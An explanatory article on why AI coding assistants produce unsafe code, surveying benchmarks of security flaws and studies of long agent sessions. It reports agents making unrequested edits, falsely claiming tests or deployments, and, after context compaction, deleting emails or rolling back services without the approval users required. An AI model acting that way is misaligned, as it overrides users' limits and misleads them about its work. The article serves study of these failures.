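# Unsafe code from AI coding assistants: security flaws, unrequested edits in long sessions, and what malware scans show

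## How coding assistants change code, and what counts as unsafe

An AI coding assistant writes or changes program code, usually in response to instructions in ordinary language. The simplest kind is autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines as a developer types. A coding agent can also read a project's files, edit them and run commands. A large language model chooses each step, and a task sometimes takes dozens of steps.

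A large share of new software now starts this way. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). On average, they estimated that agents had fully generated about 47% of the code they produced for work in the previous month. The figure is rough because respondents picked from ranges, and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and hand-written code add up to about 112%.

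People call code from AI assistants "unsafe" for different reasons. It may have a flaw that an attacker could exploit, it may bring in malware, a virus scanner may have flagged it, or the assistant may have changed something that nobody asked it to touch. These problems have different causes, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

### From request to patch

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a date filter to the sales report page of a company's internal web application, so that staff can see the sales between two dates. This request starts a session, which is the conversation, including everything the agent does in response.

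A coding assistant consists of a model and a harness. The model produces text, including requests to use tools that read files, replace lines or run commands, but it cannot alter a file on its own. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, permissions and memory, and it carries out those requests. Teaching slides on coding agents from UT Austin give Claude Fable 5 as an example of a model and Claude Code as an example of a harness. The harness has to call the model repeatedly, each time adding the result of the last step, which is why Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, describes an agent as a control loop around the model.

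Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude Code, describes its version of this loop in *How the agent loop works*. For the date filter, the steps would be roughly as follows.

1. The harness sends the model the developer's request, along with standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The model asks to read the file that lays out the sales page and the file that fetches sales from the database. The harness returns their contents.
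3. The model asks to edit both files. Two date boxes go into the page, and a condition on the date goes into the database query.
4. The model asks to run the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the application behaves as expected. One fails, because the filter leaves out sales made on the last day of the range.
5. The harness passes the failure back, the model asks for a correction, and the tests run again and pass.
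6. The model answers in plain text with no further tool requests. That ends the loop, and the text becomes the agent's final message: filter added, all tests pass.

The permission settings determine whether the developer sees edits before they are made. According to Anthropic, the harness can require approval for each edit, approve file edits automatically while still requiring approval for most other commands, or run nearly everything without approval, which the company recommends only for isolated environments. Under the last two settings, the developer can review edits only after the files have changed.

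The developer ends up with a patch, the full set of line changes to the project. Here it might be forty lines across three files, including a new test. The patch comes from comparing the files before and after the work, while the model writes the final message the same way it writes everything else. Nothing in the basic loop guarantees that the message matches the patch.

The steps also take up space in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. In Claude Code, this window fills over the session with instructions, file contents, edits and test output. The date filter would fit easily, but the total may not fit if the developer stays in the same session all afternoon and adds an export button, a chart and a database upgrade. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary, a process called compaction.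 Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. If the developer said at the start that the invoice page was off limits, that instruction could be missing from the window by the time the agent starts on the chart. Anthropic advises developers to put lasting rules in a project file that the harness supplies with every request.

### Four problems in one date filter

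The agent may have built the date filter's database query, which is a piece of text, by pasting in whatever the browser sent as the start date. The filter returns correct results when staff send dates, but an attacker could send a fragment of database language instead, and the database might execute it. This is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to query databases. It is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in otherwise legitimate code that an attacker could exploit. In *SWE-chat*, a collection of logged sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found SQL injection among the flaws in the code that those developers saved to their projects. In the date filter, nobody meant any harm, the developer asked for these lines, and the tests pass because they only send dates.

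Suppose instead that the query is safe and the problem is in the pop-up calendar. The agent adds a ready-made calendar package from a public registry, a site where programmers publish code for others to reuse. The package is malware, software made to do harm, and was built to steal passwords from the machines that install it. The agent's own code may have no flaws, and the agent has stayed within the request, since a calendar is a reasonable part of a date filter. If the package is new, a scanner may not flag it. Malware can also be in a program's own code rather than in a downloaded package.

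A scanner can also raise a false positive, which is an alarm about safe code. Suppose the company packs the finished application into a single installable file for its sales staff, and an antivirus product on one of their laptops blocks it. The file contains nothing harmful and has no exploitable flaw, but it shares some trait with malware that the antivirus vendor has seen before. The company can lose days of work dealing with the alarm.

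The remaining problem is the out-of-scope edit, a change to something the developer did not ask to have changed. It involves neither an attacker nor a scanner. Suppose that while adding the filter, the agent also changes how the invoice page rounds its totals. The new rounding may be correct, even an improvement, but some invoices now differ by a cent from what the accounts department expects, and the developer had asked for a filter on a different page. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real sessions and found two recurring patterns of what they call "self-initiated overreach". In one, a developer asks a question about the code and the agent treats it as permission to change the code. In the other, the agent expands a narrow task to include infrastructure or a redesign that nobody requested.

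Whether an out-of-scope edit is unsafe depends on what it changes. Renaming a variable in an unrelated file is only a nuisance for the reviewer, but removing the login check from the sales page so that a test can reach it also creates a vulnerability. Each of the four problems can occur alone, as the date filter shows, but one edit may well involve two of them.

### Changes that are missing, unmentioned or unneeded

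Developers also complain of "hallucinated" changes, a term with two senses. In the first, the new code relies on something that does not exist. For example, the date filter might call a conversion function that the project doesn't have. Some programming languages reject such code before it can run, while in others the error appears only when somebody uses the feature. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a study of AI-written code in public projects, reports that GitHub Copilot introduced undefined variables into librealsense, a popular open-source library for depth cameras, which caused an error when the code ran. An invented package name also counts as this kind of change, with the added danger that a stranger can register the name.

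In the second sense, the agent reports a change that it never made. For example, the final message might mention new tests for the filter when the patch contains none. Tang and colleagues place such cases under "inaccurate self-reporting", which also covers an agent that wrongly describes a change it did make as working, or that announces a successful upload or deployment when the developer's next message shows otherwise. Unlike a missing function, which the code still calls, a test that the agent never wrote leaves no trace in the code, so the developer has to compare the message with the patch to notice.

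The same comparison reveals silent edits, which are out-of-scope edits that the assistant leaves out of its report. If the final message mentions the new invoice rounding, the developer can object straight away, but if the message is only "filter added, all tests pass", the developer must spot a few changed lines in a file they had no reason to open. Session logs are a poor way to count silent edits. Tang and colleagues recorded a problem only where the developer corrected the agent or pushed back in the conversation, so their data could not include silent edits that nobody noticed.

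Unlike the other terms, unneeded code has a mechanical test. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, took 7,660 agent runs whose patches already passed the tests for their tasks. They split each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, the block counted as unneeded. The procedure scales to thousands of patches, but its accuracy depends on the tests. For example, if an agent adds a warning for when the start date falls after the end date and no test tries reversed dates, the warning counts as unneeded, although most developers would be glad to have it. On one of the study's two benchmarks, 33% of the code blocks in developers' own patches counted as unneeded by the task tests alone. Goel and colleagues therefore treat the unneeded share as an upper limit on the real excess.

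This measure is not a reliable count of out-of-scope edits, although it is much easier to automate. In the same study, Goel and colleagues checked, for each task on that benchmark, which agent code fell outside the functions (named sections of code) that the human developer's patch had changed. Only 43% of the unneeded blocks fell outside those functions, and about 38% of the blocks that did fall outside were needed for the tests to pass. The developer's patch is only one way to do a task, so its boundaries don't exactly match those of the request. Even so, unneeded code and code outside those functions overlap only loosely. The date filter could easily produce this mismatch if the agent rewrote a date function that the invoice page also uses and built the filter on it. Undoing the rewrite would break the filter's tests, so the rewrite would be needed, but any change it made to the invoices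 would still be out of scope.

### What each kind of scanner examines

Static analysis searches code for known flaw patterns without running it. A malware engine is one vendor's tool for checking files for signs of harmful software. A multi-engine service such as VirusTotal runs dozens of these engines on the same file. Behavioural detection watches a running program and raises an alarm when it behaves like malware.

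Static analysis therefore looks for flaws, while the other two methods look for harmful software. Baumann and colleagues ran a static analysis tool called Semgrep on each project before and after a saved change and counted the new security findings. The four versions of the date filter would differ greatly in how much these methods could detect.

| Version of the date filter | Static analysis | Malware engine | Behavioural detection |
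|---|---|---|---|
| Start date pasted into the database query | Can match a known flaw pattern | No harmful software to find | Little to see unless someone exploits the flaw |
| Calendar package that steals passwords | May find nothing, since theft does not require a coding flaw | Can detect the package, more easily if the vendor has seen similar ones | Can detect the theft as it happens |
| Harmless application packed into one file | No flaw to find | May raise a false positive | May raise a false positive |
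| Changed rounding on the invoice page | No flaw to find | No harmful software to find | No harmful actions to see |

A clean result from one method therefore provides little evidence about what the others check. If a developer uploads the packed application to VirusTotal and gets no detections, that is some evidence that it is not malware, but almost none about whether an attacker could misuse the start date. A clean static analysis report on the agent's own code does not cover the calendar package. All three methods miss the invoice rounding because none of them takes the developer's request as an input. To catch it, somebody has to read the patch with that request in mind, or the project needs an existing test that specifies the correct invoice totals.

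## Why models write code with security flaws

The date filter that pastes the start date into its database query does what the developer asked, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the flaw. Researchers have proposed four explanations for such flaws. Models learn from public code that contains many old mistakes, and users seldom mention security. Training rewards code that passes tests, which insecure code can also do. A model may also lack the information to tell which inputs come from strangers. Users' failure to mention security is the easiest explanation to test, and it accounts for little of the problem. The evidence for the others is indirect, because it comes mostly from counting flaws in the output of finished models.

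### Two queries that pass the same test

A program can build the date filter's query in two ways. It can join the date to the rest of the command as text, or it can use a parameterised query, which leaves a gap in the command and supplies the date separately. In Python, the two versions look like this:

```python
# Joined text
db.execute("SELECT * FROM sales WHERE day >= '" + start + "'")

# Parameterised query
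db.execute("SELECT * FROM sales WHERE day >= ?", (start,))
```

Suppose the project's test puts five sales in the database, three of them on or after 1 March 2026, and checks that the filter returns three when the start date is 2026-03-01. The joined version sends the database the command `SELECT * FROM sales WHERE day >= '2026-03-01'` and gets three sales back. The parameterised version sends the command with a placeholder, along with the date to compare, and gets the same three. Both versions pass, and they would pass any other test that sends only valid dates.

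The two versions behave differently when the value contains an apostrophe, which marks the end of a piece of text in the database language. If someone sends the date with a stray apostrophe after it, the joined command has one apostrophe too many and the database stops with a syntax error. The error is harmless, but it shows that the visitor's text has become part of the command. An attacker could then add text that makes the command valid again but changes what it does, for example to return records the page should never show. In the parameterised version, the command is fixed before the value arrives, so the database treats the apostrophe as part of a badly written date.

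A test can tell the two versions apart only if it sends something that isn't a date. A developer who thinks of doing that probably already knows about SQL injection.

### How often models choose the unsafe version

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues studied GitHub Copilot, then a new autocomplete tool, and found that about 40% of its security-relevant completions were vulnerable (cited in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Perry and colleagues at Stanford later found that developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code and more confident about its security, according to Baumann and colleagues.

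Veracode, which sells code-scanning software, has run a standard test on successive models since 2025. In the October 2026 round, the models passed 62% of the tasks on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73% (Veracode, 2026). The round covered 18 models, and the weakest scored between 44% and 50%, as Vonk (2026) reports in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*.

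The method appears in Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Each task is a single function with a gap in it, and a comment describes what the missing code should do. The model fills the gap. The prompt contains no security guidance, and every task has at least one secure solution and one insecure one. Veracode uses four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four classes of flaw:

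- SQL injection, as in the date filter.
- Cross-site scripting, where a program puts a visitor's text into a web page without neutralising it, so that another visitor's browser may run it as code.
- Log injection, where a visitor's text goes unfiltered into the program's log file and can imitate genuine entries.
- Weak cryptography, where a program protects data with a method that is no longer considered safe.

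The set has 80 tasks, five for each pairing of language and flaw class. Veracode compiles each answer where necessary and runs its own static analysis tool on it. An answer passes if the tool finds no flaw.

In the first edition, in 2025, the average pass rate was 55%, so 45% of the tasks ended with a known flaw. The average was still 55% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). By the summer it was 56%. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, and six of the eleven models scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode therefore presents the October figure as the first meaningful gain in the series.

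Vonk points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of that gain may come from the change in the list. The best score has also barely moved in a year, from 72% to 73%, a difference of less than one task out of 80. Veracode's October announcement gives 68% as the previous record, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini.

Results differ widely across the four flaw classes. The table's 2025 figures come from ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*, the summer figures from Veracode, and the October figures from Vonk.

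| Flaw class | 2025 | Summer 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 85.6% | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 80.4% | 82.5% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 13.5% | 15.4% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.4% | 12.6% |

Vonk noticed that these figures do not fit the headline, since the four October rates average about 50%, well below 62%. Veracode gives no reason. The summer report has the same kind of gap, but the cause is easier to see. Its eleven model scores average 56%, which matches its headline, but it also gives averages of 53% for large models and 51% for both medium and small ones, and no mixture of those can reach 56%. The breakdowns must cover a different set of models from the headline. Most likely they pool the more than 100 models that Veracode has tested, since the charts behind them plot models released over several years.

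If so, the table's figures would hardly change even when new models improve, because each round adds a dozen or so models to a much larger pool of old ones. The scores of individual models are consistent with this. Veracode's August 2026 follow-up, *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model*, reports that GPT-5.5 passed 50% of the cross-site scripting tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 60%, compared with an average of 15% in the summer table. GPT-5.6 Sol was still markedly weak on log injection. The table is a poor guide to how often the best current models introduce these flaws, though it gives a fair idea of which ones are harder for models to avoid.

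Each model's score is based on few tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall lead over GPT-5.5, 70% to 68%, amounts to about two tasks out of 80. Its jump in Python from 70% to 85%, which Veracode treats as the main result of the follow-up, amounts to three tasks out of 20.

These percentages come from tasks that Veracode built around a choice between a safe and an unsafe solution, so they don't measure the share of all AI-written code that has a flaw. Much ordinary code contains no such choice. A function that adds up a column of sales, for example, gives the model little opportunity to write any of the four flaws. Veracode blurs this distinction in its spring update, where it concludes that "nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known security vulnerabilities". The average also depends on the mix of tasks, and would be much higher for the same models without the log injection tasks.

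Veracode also tested the models without an agent's tools or a human reviewer, either of which could change the results in practice. It checked that the code compiled but not that it worked, so a model could pass a database task by leaving out the query. Such cases were extremely rare in a small sample that Veracode inspected by hand. Veracode also has an interest in the outcome. Vonk notes that the company's October post recommends a mid-priced model with Veracode's scanner over a top model without one.

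### Tests on whole projects

Other researchers give a coding agent a real project and require the result to be both correct and secure. The largest recent example is the Last Secure Code Benchmark (LSCBench), which Wu and colleagues published in October 2026. They turned each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages into three tasks of increasing size. In the smallest task, the agent fills in the functions that had contained the flaw. In the next, it writes whole files. In the largest, it rebuilds up to about 8,000 lines of the project, or the whole project if it is small.

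One of the vulnerabilities was in a service that runs a system command to attach storage devices to a computer. The original code let an attacker insert their own commands. The agent receives a specification of what the service must do, but no guidance on running the command safely. When the agent finishes, hidden tests check whether the service works, and another set replays an attack against the running program.

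Wu and colleagues kept a scenario only if the original flawed code passed the functional tests but failed the security test, and the repaired code passed both. As with the two database queries, code that works can still be unsafe. The researchers also had to replace many security tests from their source material. Some of the old tests searched the program's text instead of observing what it did, so a solution could pass them by including the right comments.

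Six models each worked as an agent with up to 500 turns and no internet access. They produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at 25.1% of tasks, and the other five ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. The best model secured only 12% of the vulnerabilities at all three task sizes. An agent that avoided a flaw when filling in one function often wrote the same flaw when writing the whole file, or the reverse.

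An earlier benchmark, SusVibes, showed the same gap between working and secure code, with lower scores. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 186 feature requests from open-source projects, all of which human programmers had originally met with vulnerable code. SWE-agent, an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, met 57% of the requests with working code, but only 11.8% of its solutions were secure.

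Ilya Kabanov later compared four newer models on 200 tasks, using SusVibes and CyberSecEval, which tests short pieces of code. Lagonsin (2026) reported the results in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study but said it had not designed the tests or influenced the conclusions.

| Test | Tasks | Models | Working code | Working and secure |
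|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSCBench (Wu and colleagues) | 450, in seven languages | Six, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.6–91.3% | 16.4–25.1% |
| Kabanov's study (Lagonsin) | 200, from two benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83–95% | 24–36% |
| SusVibes (Zhao and colleagues) | 186, in Python | Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent | 57% | 11.8% |

The rows can't be used to rank the models because the tasks differ in difficulty. To make LSCBench hard, Wu and colleagues favoured, for most scenarios, vulnerabilities whose fixes changed many files and lines in large projects. Compared with Kabanov's results, LSCBench's best result of 25.1% could therefore reflect harder tasks rather than weaker models. No row includes Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6-Sol, the two models that led Veracode's October test.

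The table is also not evidence that agents are less careful than people. The scenarios come from known vulnerabilities, so every project in them had already contained the flaw. A benchmark built from flaws that people happened to avoid would presumably make human developers look much better, and might make the agents look better too.

*SecureVibeBench* (2025), a benchmark for C and C++, places an agent in the situation in which a human developer first introduced a vulnerability and tests whether the agent also writes insecure code. This allows a more direct comparison between the agent and the developer, but only in cases where the developer made a mistake.

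### Flaws in code that developers kept

Benchmarks give the agent a fixed task and no human to correct it. Baumann and colleagues instead studied real work in the SWE-chat sessions, using Semgrep to compare each project before and after a saved change. They grouped the sessions by how much of the saved code the agent wrote. In human-only coding it wrote none, although it may have explained code or helped with debugging. In vibe coding it wrote more than 99%, and in collaborative coding the developer and the agent both contributed.

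| Coding mode | Findings introduced per 1,000 added lines | Findings fixed per 1,000 added lines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Collaborative | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Vibe coding | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Vibe coding introduced about one finding for every 2,100 added lines, compared with one for every 8,300 lines of human-only code. The rate for collaborative code was much closer to that of human-only code, and the two were nearly equal after subtracting the findings that each mode fixed. The presence of AI-written code therefore does not seem to be enough to explain the high vibe-coding rate. Developers who take part in the writing may catch many of the flaws, but the figures are also consistent with other explanations.

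Developers may choose vibe coding for different work than they do by hand. A developer might leave an agent to build a new web application, with forms, logins and a database, but write a small change to a mature library by hand. The web application has far more places where outside input could cause trouble, so it would produce more findings per line no matter who wrote it. The developers may also differ, since those who leave everything to the agent could have less experience or less time to review. Some sessions also involve more rounds of revision, which may add flaws. Researchers would have to assign the same tasks to the different coding modes at random to separate these influences.

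Across all modes, Baumann and colleagues found 0.13 introduced findings per 1,000 lines, barely above the human-only rate. This suggests that vibe-coded changes made up only a few per cent of the added lines, even though vibe coding accounted for 41% of sessions, so the vibe-coding rate of 0.47 is based on a small part of the code. This small share could also mean that the human-only category includes some very large changes, such as copied libraries or data files, which would lower its rate without anyone having written safer code.

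The code that Semgrep flags may also be harmless. For example, the date filter might join strings to build its query, but only after an earlier line has rejected anything that isn't a valid date. An attacker couldn't exploit that query, yet a tool that checks only for the joining would still report it. Veracode acknowledges that all static analysis tools produce some mix of false alarms and missed flaws. Its own engine follows data between functions but does not fully account for the order of statements or which branch a program takes. Veracode chose its four flaw classes partly because the engine can judge them accurately.

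Missed flaws could distort the comparison in the other direction. If an agent removes the login check from the sales page, static analysis may find no suspicious pattern in the remaining code, because the flaw is the missing check. A static analysis count can therefore be low even when the code has serious flaws. Wu and colleagues attacked the running programs instead for this reason, but such tests need a working attack for each flaw and would be very hard to prepare for the hundreds of projects in SWE-chat.

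### What the evidence says about the causes

Veracode argues that public code contains thousands of queries built by joining strings and far fewer parameterised ones, and that models reproduce the more common pattern, whether or not it is correct. It gives a similar explanation for Java, where the models passed only 31% of tasks in October, compared with 57% to 64% in the other languages. Veracode suggests that they learned from millions of lines of Java written before modern security practices.

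The argument is plausible, but Veracode did not test it, and some of its results fit it badly. Models avoid SQL injection in more than 80% of the tasks, though it should be one of the most common flaws if frequency in the training data alone decided the outcome. This is probably because public text also contains many warnings about building queries by joining strings, so models learn the remedy along with the mistake. Java also fits the theory badly, since it was the only language with a clear upward trend in the summer report even though the old Java code was still around. Specialised coding models might be expected to have absorbed more of the bad examples, but they scored 51%, against 52% for general models.

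A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the insecure examples filtered out. Some researchers have come close by further training models on curated code changes, one of several methods Wu and colleagues list. Baumann and colleagues caution that evaluations of such methods have relied largely on synthetic benchmarks.

A developer who asks for a date filter may not mention security, and none of the benchmark tasks mention it either. This omission does not seem to be the main cause of security flaws, since they persist when the prompt does mention security. Zhao and colleagues added hints about the vulnerability to the feature requests and found that this did not solve the problem. In Kabanov's study, a simple instruction to follow security best practice improved the results on whole projects by only 1 to 8 percentage points.

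Kabanov's results also suggest that models write flawed code because they fail to apply what they know, rather than out of simple ignorance. When asked directly, the models could often name the right defence. In several cases that Kabanov examined closely, a model described the exact defence in its planning notes and then wrote code without it. The models also reproduced flaws that had been public before their training.

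Rewards during training could explain that gap. AI companies improve coding models partly by giving them programming tasks and reinforcing the attempts that pass the tests. If those tests send only valid dates, the joined query and the parameterised query earn the same reward, so training does not favour the safe one. Veracode makes this argument in its spring update and adds that companies compete on how quickly a tool produces working code.

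The results fit this explanation. The newest models Kabanov tested solved 83% to 95% of the tasks correctly, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but security lagged behind. In one of the tests, the model with the most correct code came last on security. Models have also improved faster at finding and exploiting flaws than at avoiding them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, up from 47.9% for GPT-5.5. The score on Veracode's test rose by two points between the same two models.

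A gap of this kind would also appear if secure code were harder to write than working code, and outsiders cannot see exactly what each company rewards. If this explanation is right, though, scores should rise when companies start to reward secure code, even without a great advance in general ability. Veracode thinks a change of this kind may explain GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement in Python, where many unsafe choices are short and easy to describe in a rule, but a difference of three tasks is too small to confirm this.

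The argument that models write flawed code because they lack knowledge about inputs is based on the contrast between the four flaw classes. A parameterised query is safe wherever the data comes from, so a model can always use one without knowing the rest of the program. Log injection depends more on where the text comes from. Logging a message that the program generated itself is harmless, but logging one that a visitor partly typed may be a flaw. A model usually can't tell which it is from the function in Veracode's test. Veracode calls this an architectural limitation of the models, and its summer report predicted that cross-site scripting and log injection would remain the models' weakest areas until they can trace data through a whole application.

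That prediction goes too far for cross-site scripting. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 60% of those tasks while seeing no more of the surrounding program than earlier models had. According to Vonk, this is possible because modern web tools offer a standard way to insert text into a page so that the browser never runs it, and a model can learn to use that method routinely. Chris Wysopal of Veracode does not take the gains as proof that models have learned to follow data through a program. Using the standard method removes the flaw whether or not they have, at least where that method suits the page.

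Agents can usually look up the context that is missing from Veracode's test. In the smaller LSCBench tasks, the agents could open the rest of the project and read the code that calls the function they were writing. Five of the six models still secured fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and the sixth secured slightly more than a quarter. Extra turns did not help. Access to the project is evidently not enough if nothing prompts the agent to trace where a value comes from.

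The project may not contain all the information an agent needs to write secure code. Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy, such as a rule about who may do what. If a company's sales staff should see only the figures for their own region, but nobody has written that down, an agent can build a date filter with a safe query and still show all staff the figures for every region.

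## What goes wrong as a session grows long

An agent may need only a dozen steps to build the date filter. If the developer stays in the same session for the export button, the chart and the database upgrade, the agent may take several hundred steps, and its work can get worse. Researchers have proposed four reasons. Early instructions may lose influence as text piles up after them, and compaction may remove an instruction. When somebody edits a file, the agent's copy goes out of date. The agent may also build on its own earlier mistakes.

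Long sessions would contain more failures than short ones even if none of these explanations were true. If an agent had a constant 1% chance of making an unwanted edit at each step, 18% of 20-step sessions and 87% of 200-step sessions would contain at least one. Developers probably also use long sessions for harder work. The most informative experiments therefore keep the task the same and change only the amount of text, the number of turns or the contents of the context window.

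### Early instructions lose influence

A rule from the developer's first message stays in the context window until compaction, but the model may follow it less reliably as the window fills. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on compaction, describes earlier work on "context rot", a loss of accuracy as the context grows, even though all the relevant information is still there. The reported losses range from 13.9% to 85%.

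*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), a paper on the coding agent OpenDev, describes the same problem. In its example, an agent has a standing instruction to run the tests after every edit but stops doing so late in a long session, although the instruction is still at the top of the context. OpenDev now inserts short reminders just before the point where the agent would otherwise go wrong. The paper draws on practical experience and gives no measured rate for the problem.

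*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more controlled test, which kept the rules fixed as the conversation grew. During a routine debugging session, Mistral Large 3 had to include an incident number in every answer and avoid bullet points. At turn 13, it included the number in 100% of its answers but used bullet points in 63% of them, although nobody had asked it to break the rule. Three of the four models with data for each rule followed "always" rules significantly more often than "never" rules. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, avoided bullet points throughout, so a long conversation does not always cause this decline.

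The gap may be partly because every answer with an incident number gives the model another example to copy, while an answer without bullet points contains no reminder of the rule. An instruction to leave the invoice page alone is also a "never" rule, though a model might follow a ban on editing a file more reliably than a ban on bullet points.

The evidence from coding agents is weaker. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) examined instructions in the kind of project file that Anthropic recommends for lasting rules. The odds that an agent followed the target instruction fell by about 5.6% on average with each additional function it wrote. At a steady rate, an agent that began at 90% compliance would be at about 84% ten functions later. The actual decline was uneven, and the researchers noticed it only while analysing the data for other questions. Later functions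 may also have differed from earlier ones in ways that affected compliance. In one group of runs, agents that had missed the instruction once followed it 55% of the time afterwards, so they had not lost it permanently. Putting a rule in a project file can protect it from compaction, but apparently doesn't prevent agents from sometimes failing to follow it.

### Compaction drops rules

Suppose the developer starts the session with a rule that nobody may change the invoice code without approval from the accounts department. The rule takes up 30 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The agent then reads 80 files of 2,500 tokens each. The files alone total 200,000 tokens, so with the rule they overflow a 200,000-token context window, and the harness has to compact the context.

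In practice, compaction would come sooner. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most harnesses start it at 90% to 95% of the window. The agent would reach that point between the 72nd and 76th file, or earlier once its edits and test output are included. At 180,000 tokens, the rule makes up one part in 6,000 of the text. A 2,000-token summary that shrank everything equally would leave a third of a token for the rule, so the rule survives only if the model writing the summary picks it out as important. Several recent models have windows of about a million tokens, which would postpone the problem to roughly the 400th file.

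Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether an agent still follows a user's restriction after its context is compacted. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until the user said so. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the researchers then sent a short message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent then deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

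Only 25 of the 100 summaries had kept the rule. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions without it (37%) and in two of the 25 sessions with it (8%). The message to continue came only after compaction, so it could explain part of the difference between before and after. Wang and colleagues therefore reran the sessions with the same summaries and mailboxes but restated the rule in that message. Deletions then occurred in 13 sessions instead of 30, so the missing rule caused many of the deletions, but not all. Some may have come from the wording of the summaries, since in at least one the task had changed from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

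*The Missing Boundary* (2026) isolates the effect of the missing rule more cleanly. In one scenario, an agent has to restore a failed service and could do so by returning to an earlier version, but it must first wait for approval from the person in charge of releases. Agents never broke such limits when the compaction summaries kept them, but the violation rate rose to 87% when the summaries left them out. Putting the missing limit back prevented the violation in the same task and environment.

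How often a summary drops a rule depends heavily on the model. Salle and colleagues used a benchmark in which agents rebuild an existing command-line program under three rules: they may not copy the original, go online, or wrap the original in new code. Although the instructions for writing summaries asked for any constraints that should persist, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

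The average number of missing rules across the models rose from 0.92 at the first compaction to 1.93 at the tenth and 2.65 at the thirtieth. Each new summary builds on the last one, so a dropped rule stays lost unless somebody repeats it. Part of the rise may reflect the mix of models, because the two GPT models compacted often and dropped more rules than Claude Opus 4.6.

Salle and colleagues then turned to real work. They took 44 of the SWE-chat sessions in which compaction had occurred, extracted 269 instructions that developers had given beforehand, and checked whether the next summary contained them. It lacked 19% of them, or 24.5% when a different model did the checking. The losses were uneven:

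- Summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build.
- They dropped 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as a request to follow a certain procedure.
- They dropped 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone.

The ban on changing the invoice code belongs to the last group. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. The agent can also find traces of a date filter by rereading the project's files, but a ban leaves none. The study did not measure whether the agents later broke the instructions missing from the summaries, and some developers may have repeated their instructions or kept them in a project file.

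Wang and colleagues found much larger losses in their own tests. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the rules the researchers inserted into long transcripts, and no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 rules from real programming tasks. Most of their tests used smaller open models and placed a single rule at the start of a transcript of about 100,000 tokens. The SWE-chat figures are probably a better guide to what users of commercial coding agents experience, although they come from only 44 sessions.

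### The agent works from an old copy of a file

When an agent edits a file it has already read, the old copy stays in the context window. An edit can also make what the agent knows about other files outdated. Suppose the agent reads an invoice page that uses a shared date function, then changes the format the function returns. The text of the invoice page hasn't changed, but the page may now display its dates differently.

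In *StateTape*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much outdated text builds up in a coding agent's context. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 on 48 tasks, each taking an open-source project from one version to the next. They examined the context at 403 moments, each just before a burst of edits, and labelled which parts the agent still needed.

The agent did not need 73.4% of the tokens in its context. Of these unneeded tokens, 72.3% described code that the agent had since changed, so outdated text made up about 53% of the context. The context also lacked 58.5% of the tokens the agent needed. The missing tokens were mostly from functions that used the code the agent was about to change, or functions which that code used.

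The surplus grew with the number of edits. Before the first edit, the context held 5,900 tokens, 74% of which were unneeded. After the thirtieth, it held 28,600, of which 80% were unneeded. Even 28,600 tokens is a small fraction of a modern context window, so an agent can accumulate outdated copies long before compaction.

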